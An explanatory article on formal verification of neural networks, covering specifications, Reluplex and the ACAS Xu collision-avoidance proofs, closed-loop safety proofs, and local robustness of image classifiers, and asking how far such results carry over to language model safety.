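# Why verification results on small control networks rarely transfer to language model safety

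## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that the network meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The practice grew out of verifying ordinary programs. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that proofs about programs still work much as Turing's did, by establishing a small fact about each instruction and then combining those facts. Interest in verifying neural networks grew after 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. Since 2020 researchers have held a yearly contest for verification programs, the International Verification of Neural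 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

Developers and users also want assurances about language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. These models are far larger than small control networks, and they produce text. How much the proofs about small networks can help depends on what has been proved and about which object.

### The network and the specification

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a function f that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and passes every result through a simple "activation" function. The most common one in the verification literature is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is "on" when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Both pieces are straight lines, so a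 ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is a linear formula.

Having a network's formula is not the same as understanding it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two networks with the same layout of two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One has weights of 1, −1 and 0 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and nobody could tell what it does by looking at them. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it seems to approximate the maximum. But it returns 92.79 for (4, 93), and the weights give 997.27 for (0, 1000), so the error grows as the inputs do.

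To prove anything about such a network, someone first has to write down what is to be proved. The usual form, as in Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, is

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

A specification consists of a set of inputs, X, and a condition on the output, ψ (psi). For an image classifier, X might contain every picture in which no pixel differs by more than 0.1 from one particular handwritten 7, and ψ might require that the score for "7" stay the highest. Specialists call this property local robustness. In VNN-LIB, the file format that most verification programs read, a simple specification is a list of lower and upper bounds on the inputs followed by an inequality between outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends the format so that one specification can relate several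 networks, or several runs of the same one. Some fairness conditions need this because they compare the outputs for two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender.

None of these specifications defines the network's task. Turing could prove a factorial routine correct because mathematics already defines the factorial, but there is no such definition of a picture of a cat. Bollig adds that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. So verifiers prove narrower properties that the designer also wants, such as that small changes to the input do not flip the answer or that a robot does not drive towards an obstacle. Albarghouthi reports that a number of people in the field, himself included, think writing the specification is harder than proving that a network meets it.

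### Why testing is not enough

A test checks one input, but a specification holds only if its condition is true of every input in X, and X is nearly always too large to test exhaustively. A network with just two inputs, one between −1 and 1 and the other between 0 and 1, both stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, has about 2 × 10^18 possible input pairs. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 72 years to check them all, and each further input between 0 and 1 would multiply that time by about a billion.

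Verification programs therefore search X for a counterexample, an x for which ψ(f(x)) is false, instead of confirming the condition input by input. If a program finds one, the property fails, and anybody can confirm this by running the network once. If the program shows that none can exist, it has proved the property. VNN-LIB files are already written as descriptions of the counterexample to look for. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two tools give conflicting results, the competition's rules place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, since it can produce the offending input.

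Testers also search for counterexamples, often with clever methods. If they find none, they have learned only that those attempts failed, whereas a verifier must prove that X contains no counterexamples.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown", or it can run out of time. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer other than "unknown". Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound, and one that always prints "proved" is complete. The hard part is achieving both, or keeping soundness while giving up as little completeness as possible.

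### A proof by hand

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a toy network small enough to verify on paper. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units. Its output is

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

One input is enough to disprove the claim that y always stays above −0.5. At x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.7, the first unit outputs 0.6, the second outputs 0, and y = −0.6.

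A different condition is that y is never greater than 0. Testing a single input can't prove this, but checking all four combinations of the two units' on/off states can.

| First unit | Second unit | Where this happens | What y equals there |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| off | on | nowhere | – |
| on | off | x₁ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | −2x₁, which is negative |
| on | on | x₁ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | −2x₁ + x₁ − x₂ = −x₁ − x₂, which is negative |

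The "off, on" row is empty because the first unit is off only when x₁ ≤ 0 and the second is on only when x₁ > x₂, which cannot both be true when x₂ is never below 0. In the other three rows, y is zero or less. The four rows cover every input in the set, so the property holds for all of them, including inputs that are never tested.

The proof holds only for inputs in the set it started from. If x₂ is allowed to go down to −1, the same network gives y = 1 at the input (0, −1), which is outside that set.

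A quicker argument bounds each term separately. The first term is at most 0 and the second is at most 1, so y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y ≤ 0, so a verifier that stopped there would have to return "unknown". Bound propagation, the fast and sound technique behind most modern tools, routinely has this problem, and the standard remedy is to split into cases.

Each ReLU unit that is split can double the number of cases, so N units give up to 2^N combinations, and 300 units give up to about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers stay practical by discarding most combinations early, and the order of the splits matters a good deal. In the proof above, starting with the second unit leaves only two cases to check. If it is off, y is −ReLU(2x₁), which is never above 0 whether the first unit is on or off. If it is on, the first must be on as well. Starting with the first unit leaves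 three cases, because when it is on, the second can still be either on or off. When Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the next split on the ACAS Xu networks, average verification time fell by between 6% and 56%, depending on the queries and on the hand-written rule they compared it with. The worst case still takes exponential time as far as anyone knows, because the general problem is NP-complete, and no fast method is known for problems in that class.

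The table treats x₁ and x₂ as real numbers and the arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In standard double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were deliberately sabotaged, the experiment gives little reason to think that ordinary verified networks go wrong often. It does show that a property proved for a network's formula can fail when a computer runs the network. The 2026 competition settled on a compromise. A counterexample's input must lie exactly inside X, and if its output misses the violation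 by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points but cannot use the result to overturn another tool's proof.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a text of several paragraphs has hundreds. The model replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The network takes the whole sequence of embeddings and returns an estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or the text reaches its maximum length.

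There are two basic ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. Temperatures near zero amount to greedy decoding, and higher ones make rare tokens more likely. *Heads or Tails* (2025) separates the network, which maps a text to a list of probabilities, from the sampling function, which takes those probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Setting rounding aside, all the randomness is in the sampling function, so the same prompt and random numbers always produce the same answer.

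A single step of a language model is a function f of the kind verifiers deal with. Baptista and colleagues compare it with a classifier of handwritten digits, which takes 784 pixel values and returns ten probabilities. The language model's step returns tens of thousands of probabilities, and its input has no fixed length. A specification for that step could require that, for every prompt in X, the most probable next token is "Sorry".

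But users read whole answers, which may take hundreds of steps, and the input to each step includes the tokens chosen earlier. The formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero, so under plain sampling every possible text has some chance of appearing. "Never writes this" then has to become "writes this with probability below some limit", unless the sampling function cuts off the unlikely tokens.

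### What people want guaranteed

Developers have begun to publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists uses that the company will not accept in any deployment, such as helping to create biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override. One forbids the model from undermining the "chain of command", the ranking that determines whose instructions the model follows when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can set aside.

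OpenAI calls the document a target and does not claim that its models already behave as it describes. It also concedes that no training process can cover every situation. The company tests how close the models come by running them through a collection of representative scenarios, which has the same limits as testing any other network.

The wish behind these rules is easy to phrase like a specification: for every prompt and every outcome of the random draws, the answer gives no usable help with a biological weapon. This has the same form as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", but it is less clear that the content matches. A computer can check an inequality such as "y ≤ 0", whereas "no usable help" is a judgement about what a reader could do with a text. Honesty is even harder to define.

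### Three senses of transfer

A result about a small controller could carry over to a language model in three senses, which are easy to run together.

The method transfers if the procedure that produced the proof also runs on the new system and finishes in a reasonable time. The case split above works in principle on any ReLU network, but at 300 units, and even more so at billions of weights, whether it finishes in time depends on how many cases the program can skip.

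A theorem transfers to a new system if the proved statement is evidence about that system. "y ≤ 0" is a fact about one set of weights and one set of inputs. Bollig's two networks share a layout, but a proof that one computes the maximum exactly is no evidence about the other. A theorem can still apply beyond its own network, for instance when that network is a working part of a larger system.

The property transfers if someone can state it for the new system, using an X and a ψ that express what was intended. Local robustness makes sense for any classifier whose inputs can change by small amounts, but "turn away from the approaching aircraft" makes sense only for a system whose inputs describe an aircraft.

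One kind of transfer can succeed where another fails. A verifier might accept a language model as input with nothing worth proving about it, because nobody has specified a property to check. The property "never outputs this exact password" is precise, but proving it for every possible prompt might still be far from feasible. When someone cites a verification result for a small network in an argument about language model safety, it therefore matters whether they are relying on the method, the theorem or the property, and whether the missing piece is computing power or a statement of what to prove.

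## How were the ACAS Xu networks verified, and did that make the aircraft safe?

Large passenger aircraft carry a device that tracks nearby traffic and instructs the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS, the device in use since the 1990s, follows a long list of hand-written rules. ACAS X, its intended successor, looks up its instructions in a table of numbers.

In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain how engineers build the table. The engineers write a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, large for a collision and small for an alert. A program works backwards in time from the collision and calculates the expected penalty of every available manoeuvre in every situation on a grid. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the manoeuvre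 with the lowest expected penalty.

ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft, and it gives instructions to turn as well as to climb and descend. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the full calculation of its table for turns fills hundreds of gigabytes, and even a table thinned out by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 gigabytes. The latest versions of one common flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to verify a prototype made up of 45 networks, which together needed less than 3 megabytes.

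Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The remaining five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network passes these inputs through six layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

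Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Guy Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because simulations, like other tests, check only the inputs that are run.

### Two of the ten properties

They wrote ten specifications. These are the numerical ranges for two of them, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

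| | Property 3 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 |
| Direction of intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Relative heading of intruder | 3.10 or more | −3.141592 to −3.136592 |
| Own speed | 980 or more | 100 to 400 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 or more | 0 to 400 |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "strong right" has the lowest score |
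| Networks tested | 42 | 1 |

A relative heading close to 3.14 or −3.14 means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. In property 3, the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and the network must not output "clear of conflict" but may advise any turn in either direction. In property 5, the intruder is very close and approaching from the left, and the only acceptable output is a strong right turn.

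The properties cover input sets of very different sizes. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that range by volume. Property 7 covers the whole range for one network and forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large.

### How Reluplex searches

To test property 3, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input inside the ranges for which the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four. These conditions are all linear inequalities. If the network were also linear, the simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s, would quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists.

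Simplex keeps a list of variables, each with a lower and an upper bound, and equations that link them. It also keeps a current guess at their values. When a variable is out of bounds, the method moves it back and adjusts other variables in the same equations to compensate, which may push one of those out of bounds. It repeats this until all the variables are within their bounds, at which point the guess is a solution. If a variable is out of bounds and every variable that could bring it back is already at its limit, the conditions have no solution.

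ReLU units are not linear, so simplex cannot handle them directly, and 300 units have too many on/off combinations to try one by one. Reluplex (the name combines ReLU and simplex) gives each unit two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. It initially allows f to differ from max(0, b) and treats each mismatch as one more fault to repair.

Guy Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden units and one output y. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

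| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

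The answer is x = 0.5, and Reluplex reached it without ever splitting into cases.

Now suppose x can only go up to 0.4. Then b₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, so f₁ is at most 0.4. Since b₂ is never positive, f₂ is 0. That makes y at most 0.4, but y must be at least 0.5, so no solution exists. Reluplex tightens bounds this way throughout the search. Whenever the bounds show that a unit's b can only be positive or only negative, the program can fix that unit as on or off and skip the other case.

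Repairs can also repeat without reaching a solution. If Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. A proof requires both cases to end in a contradiction. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the tightened bounds to determine whether each remaining unit was on or off. When the program reaches a contradiction, it identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

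### What it proved, and how long it took

Guy Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Four of the five were SMT solvers, programs that combine logic with arithmetic. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the queries. Yices solved two, in 1 second and 37 seconds, and MathSat solved the same two, but took 34 minutes on one and 2 hours 43 minutes on the other. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. Every query had a solution, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find solutions, not the harder task of proving that none exist.

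The ten properties demanded that harder work:

| Property | Requirement | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 networks proved, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
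| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, after "weak right": "strong left" | proved | 28 |
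| 10 | Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | proved | 5.5 |

These results were remarkable for 2017, when earlier dedicated tools could handle networks of only 10 to 20 hidden units. Hardware and methods have improved much since then. The properties became a regular benchmark, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gave each tool 116 seconds per query.

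Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but on reflection Guy Katz and colleagues decided that the networks were behaving acceptably and the specification was at fault. The design favours repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory the networks may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between a network and the table it imitated. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The program could not determine whether property 7 held, because the property's input set covered everything the network accepts.

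Guy Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points of one network, using five neighbourhood sizes at each point. Reluplex settled all 25 queries, the slowest in about four hours. They tried to verify global robustness too, which requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs, but managed it only for small networks. The global check involves encoding two copies of the network and letting the inputs to both range over the whole input space.

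All of these results are subject to rounding error. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

### Why the general problem is hard

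*Reluplex* also proves that this kind of verification is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input to a given ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. NP-completeness means, first, that when the answer is yes, a computer can confirm it quickly from some short piece of evidence. Second, every other problem whose yes answers can be confirmed this way can be quickly translated into a question about a ReLU network, so a fast general verifier would solve all of them quickly.

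The translation starts from logical formulas. Take a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not C" is 1 − C, and "A or B or D" is

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − D),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all clauses and require the total to equal the number of clauses. An input that meets this requirement is a solution to the formula, so a verifier that could always answer quickly could also solve any such formula quickly.

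In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both halves of the NP-completeness proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues had offered the satisfying input as the short piece of evidence that membership in NP requires, but inputs are real numbers, and the proof didn't limit how many digits they might need. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern of the ReLU units instead. For an ACAS Xu network, this pattern consists of 300 yes-or-no choices. Once those are fixed, the rest is a linear problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

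The other gap lay in the translation. Verifiers accept inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, so the network needs a component that rules out values such as 0.4. The original component calculated

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for some tiny ε, and required z to be between 0 and ε. With ε = 0.01 and x = 0.4, both terms are zero and 0.4 passes. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

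z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

and required z = 0, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Guy Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired this part in their own way in an extended version of their paper, though the gap about the size of the evidence remained there.

The theorem was right despite the error in its first proof, and the repaired version is stronger. The problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that it stays hard when the weights and constants can take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. But for any fixed number of ReLU units, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

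NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and specifications, so it does not imply that any particular query is hard. In the 2017 results, Reluplex's deepest search was on property 8, where it nested at most 69 splits out of a possible 300.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each is a condition on a single run of a network. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property because it depends on the whole sequence of advisories and aircraft movements. The network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a second later a network runs again on the new inputs.

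The two properties in the table of ranges show that a network can satisfy a property without keeping the aircraft safe. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass in less than a second, during which a strong turn shifts an aircraft sideways by a little over 20 feet. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Property 5 concerns aircraft that are at most 400 feet apart, with no time left until they lose vertical separation. If two aircraft are at the same altitude when either property applies, the advisories that could have kept them safely apart were the earlier ones.

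Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property itself for the same family of networks. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Real conditions are harder, so a system that fails under these has no claim to be safe in practice. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. Their positions are checked once per second, and the encounter is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

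Their method rests on two ideas. One is quantization, which means they round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. A rounded input has only finitely many possible values, so a program can run the network on each of them without reasoning about ReLU units. The amount of work depends on the number of grid cells, which grows very fast with the number of inputs, and not on the network's size or design.

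The other idea, backreachability, is to start from the collision. The near-collision zone is small, so few cells cover it. For each cell the program does the following:

1. It assumes that the last advisory was, say, a weak left turn, and uses the equations of motion to calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
2. It runs the networks on every rounded state in that earlier region, to see whether they would really have issued a weak left turn there. It discards the states where they would not.
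3. It repeats the procedure from the states that remain, going back another second each time.

If the trail dies out for every cell and every advisory, no starting condition leads to a collision, so the rounded system is safe. If a trail reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the program has found a complete route to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and try again. They prove that this process must end in either a safety proof for a rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

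A grid with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees divided the near-collision zone into 1,267,200 cases. The program usually found a collision in the original, unrounded system in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is flying too slowly to get out of the way. Bak and Tran think that a longer range might fix this. They were more worried by a second encounter, in which the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. These angles represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the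 network's input range.

Because many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. The restriction is severe, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. At 964 feet per second they again found a collision in the original system. Even at high speed, the proof covers only a system that rounds its inputs, which an aircraft could be built to do, and not the original networks.

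Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in the earlier simulations. With the aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. These rates don't estimate real risk, because the encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles instead of following actual traffic.

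Aviation authorities judge such systems by a risk ratio: the probability of a near collision with the system, divided by the probability without it. Sydney Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both do and the pilots comply. No collision-avoidance system is safe in every case, so the prototype can't be expected to be either. Bak and Tran note that a fast enough intruder could always force a collision by manoeuvring, but the intruder they model flies straight. The average can also look good while the system steers some aircraft into collisions they would have escaped. At the least, the 2017 proofs did not reveal this. They were about the same family of networks, but they did not establish that aircraft using those networks would be safe.

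### What the adopted system uses

The title of Bak and Tran's paper refers to an "early prototype", whereas the version of ACAS X that regulators accepted is still a table. Sydney Katz and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop ACAS X, describe its logic as an optimised numeric table and say that ACAS Xu also looks up its turns in a table. They present the neural compression as research and credit it with helping to start the field of neural network verification. Confidence in the adopted system comes from simulation, flight tests and review by standards committees. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, followed by a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States.

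Researchers are still interested in compressing the tables because the memory problem remains. Christensen and colleagues study a hybrid of a network and a small table, which they call a Safety Net. They run the network on every point of the original grid and store the correct answer in the small table wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In their best designs, the network is right on at least 97% of the points, and the hybrid is almost a thousand times smaller than a simplified table of turns and more than ten times smaller than a table of climbs and descents.

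The result matches the original table exactly at every grid point. The table serves as a complete specification of the right answer, which is rare for a neural network. But the guarantee doesn't cover inputs between the grid points, and any errors in the table carry over. The study also used simplified tables, and the full ACAS X tables are up to ten thousand times larger.

### Closed-loop proofs where the dynamics are known

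Closed-loop proofs are possible. Before Bak and Tran, other researchers had proved a simplified horizontal system safe for two fixed speeds, using 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran applied their method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition", also has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 such benchmarks.

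These tools mostly work forwards. They take the set of all allowed starting states, calculate bounds on what the network can output for them, and use the equations of motion to bound where the system can be at the next control step. They then repeat this from the new set. The bounds include some slack, which accumulates with each round. The proof succeeds if the growing set stays clear of the forbidden region throughout the period being checked.

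In a cruise-control benchmark, the network must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes suddenly. All four tools proved that it does in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds, but for a narrow set of starting conditions in which the cars' speeds vary by less than 1%. In another benchmark, a drone with 12 state variables must reach a target altitude and hold it within a five-second window. One tool proved this in 33 seconds. Another took almost an hour and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces, and a third succeeded only after shrinking the ranges of the starting states by a factor of 100.

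Verification gave mixed results for VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. The tools checked whether an aircraft starting at each of four rates of descent would avoid a near collision for ten seconds. For a pilot who always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, they proved safety at the two slowest rates and found violations at the other two. For a pilot who always makes the worst permitted choice, only the slowest rate was safe.

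A spacecraft-docking benchmark has remained unsolved for years, although it has only four state variables, simple dynamics and a controller with two layers of 256 units. The safety condition is difficult to prove because it is a speed limit that depends non-linearly on distance. The spacecraft behaves well in simulations, but the calculated set of states it could reach grows too large to be useful. One tool proved the condition for half the range of starting speeds. Results across all 12 benchmarks were essentially the same as in 2025, though some proofs became faster. None of the networks had more than about a thousand units, and Sasaki and colleagues contrast them with the larger networks that tools can analyse in isolation.

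A different approach removes the need to follow the system through time. Suppose someone can find a function V that assigns a number to every state s, and that satisfies these conditions:

- V(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- V(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If V(s) ≤ 0, then V(F(s)) ≤ 0, where F(s) is the state one step later under the network's control.

The system starts with V at or below zero and no step can raise V above zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This makes V a safety certificate. A Lyapunov function is similar, but it is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step, which shows that the system settles at the target.

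V can be a neural network trained alongside the controller. Each condition concerns at most one step, so an ordinary verifier can check it as an open-loop property of a larger formula that contains the controller, the equations of motion and V. The yearly verification competition includes such problems. Its cersyve benchmark, part of the 2026 edition (Ladner et al.), covers safety certificates, and its LSNC-ReLU benchmark covers Lyapunov functions.

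Both approaches depend on F. For a car or a drone, F comes from physics, but Bak and Tran had to assume it for the intruder. A chatbot also works in a loop, but with a user, and nobody has equations for what users will type next.

Even with good equations, the result can depend on details of the model. One ARCH-COMP benchmark asks whether a network can bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there. Three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and holding it constant in between, and they proved that it can. The fourth tool supports only continuous updating, and with continuous updating the same network, with the same pendulum and starting states, misses the deadline.

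## What changed when verification moved from aircraft to images?

The ACAS Xu specifications came from the job the networks had to do. No formula defines a picture of a cat, so researchers who wanted to verify image classifiers turned to a known fault instead. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give a wrong label. Researchers call inputs changed in this way adversarial examples. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a well-known example in which faint noise changes a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

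Most of the early proofs concerned two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each stored as 784 brightness values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and ships, each stored as 3,072 values. Each collection has 10,000 test images that people have labelled.

### A property about stability

A classifier F is locally robust at an image x, with radius ε, if

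for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The double bars stand for a distance, and the choice of distance determines which changes are allowed. Under the ℓ∞ distance, all the values may change at once, but none by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, every colour value in a photograph can rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. It limits the total change, so a few values can change a lot.

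Verifiers work with the network's scores. If c is the correct class, the output condition is

f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every other class j.

These are linear inequalities, as for ACAS Xu, so the same programs could in principle handle both, but the input sets are very different. Property 3 let five quantities vary over about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range. At ε = 8/255, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can vary, but only over about one part in 10^3694 of the space of possible images. That region still contains about 10^3780 different images.

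The formula also never mentions cats. Property 3 ruled out a particular bad piece of advice, whereas local robustness requires only that the answer stay the same near x, whatever the answer is. A program that labels every picture "cat" is locally robust everywhere. To exclude such cases, researchers report certified accuracy:

certified accuracy = (test images classified correctly and proved locally robust) ÷ (all test images).

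A program that always answers "cat" scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at any ε, because a tenth of the test images are cats. The human labels on the 10,000 test images now connect the score to the task, while the specification only requires that the program's answer stay the same within ε of each image.

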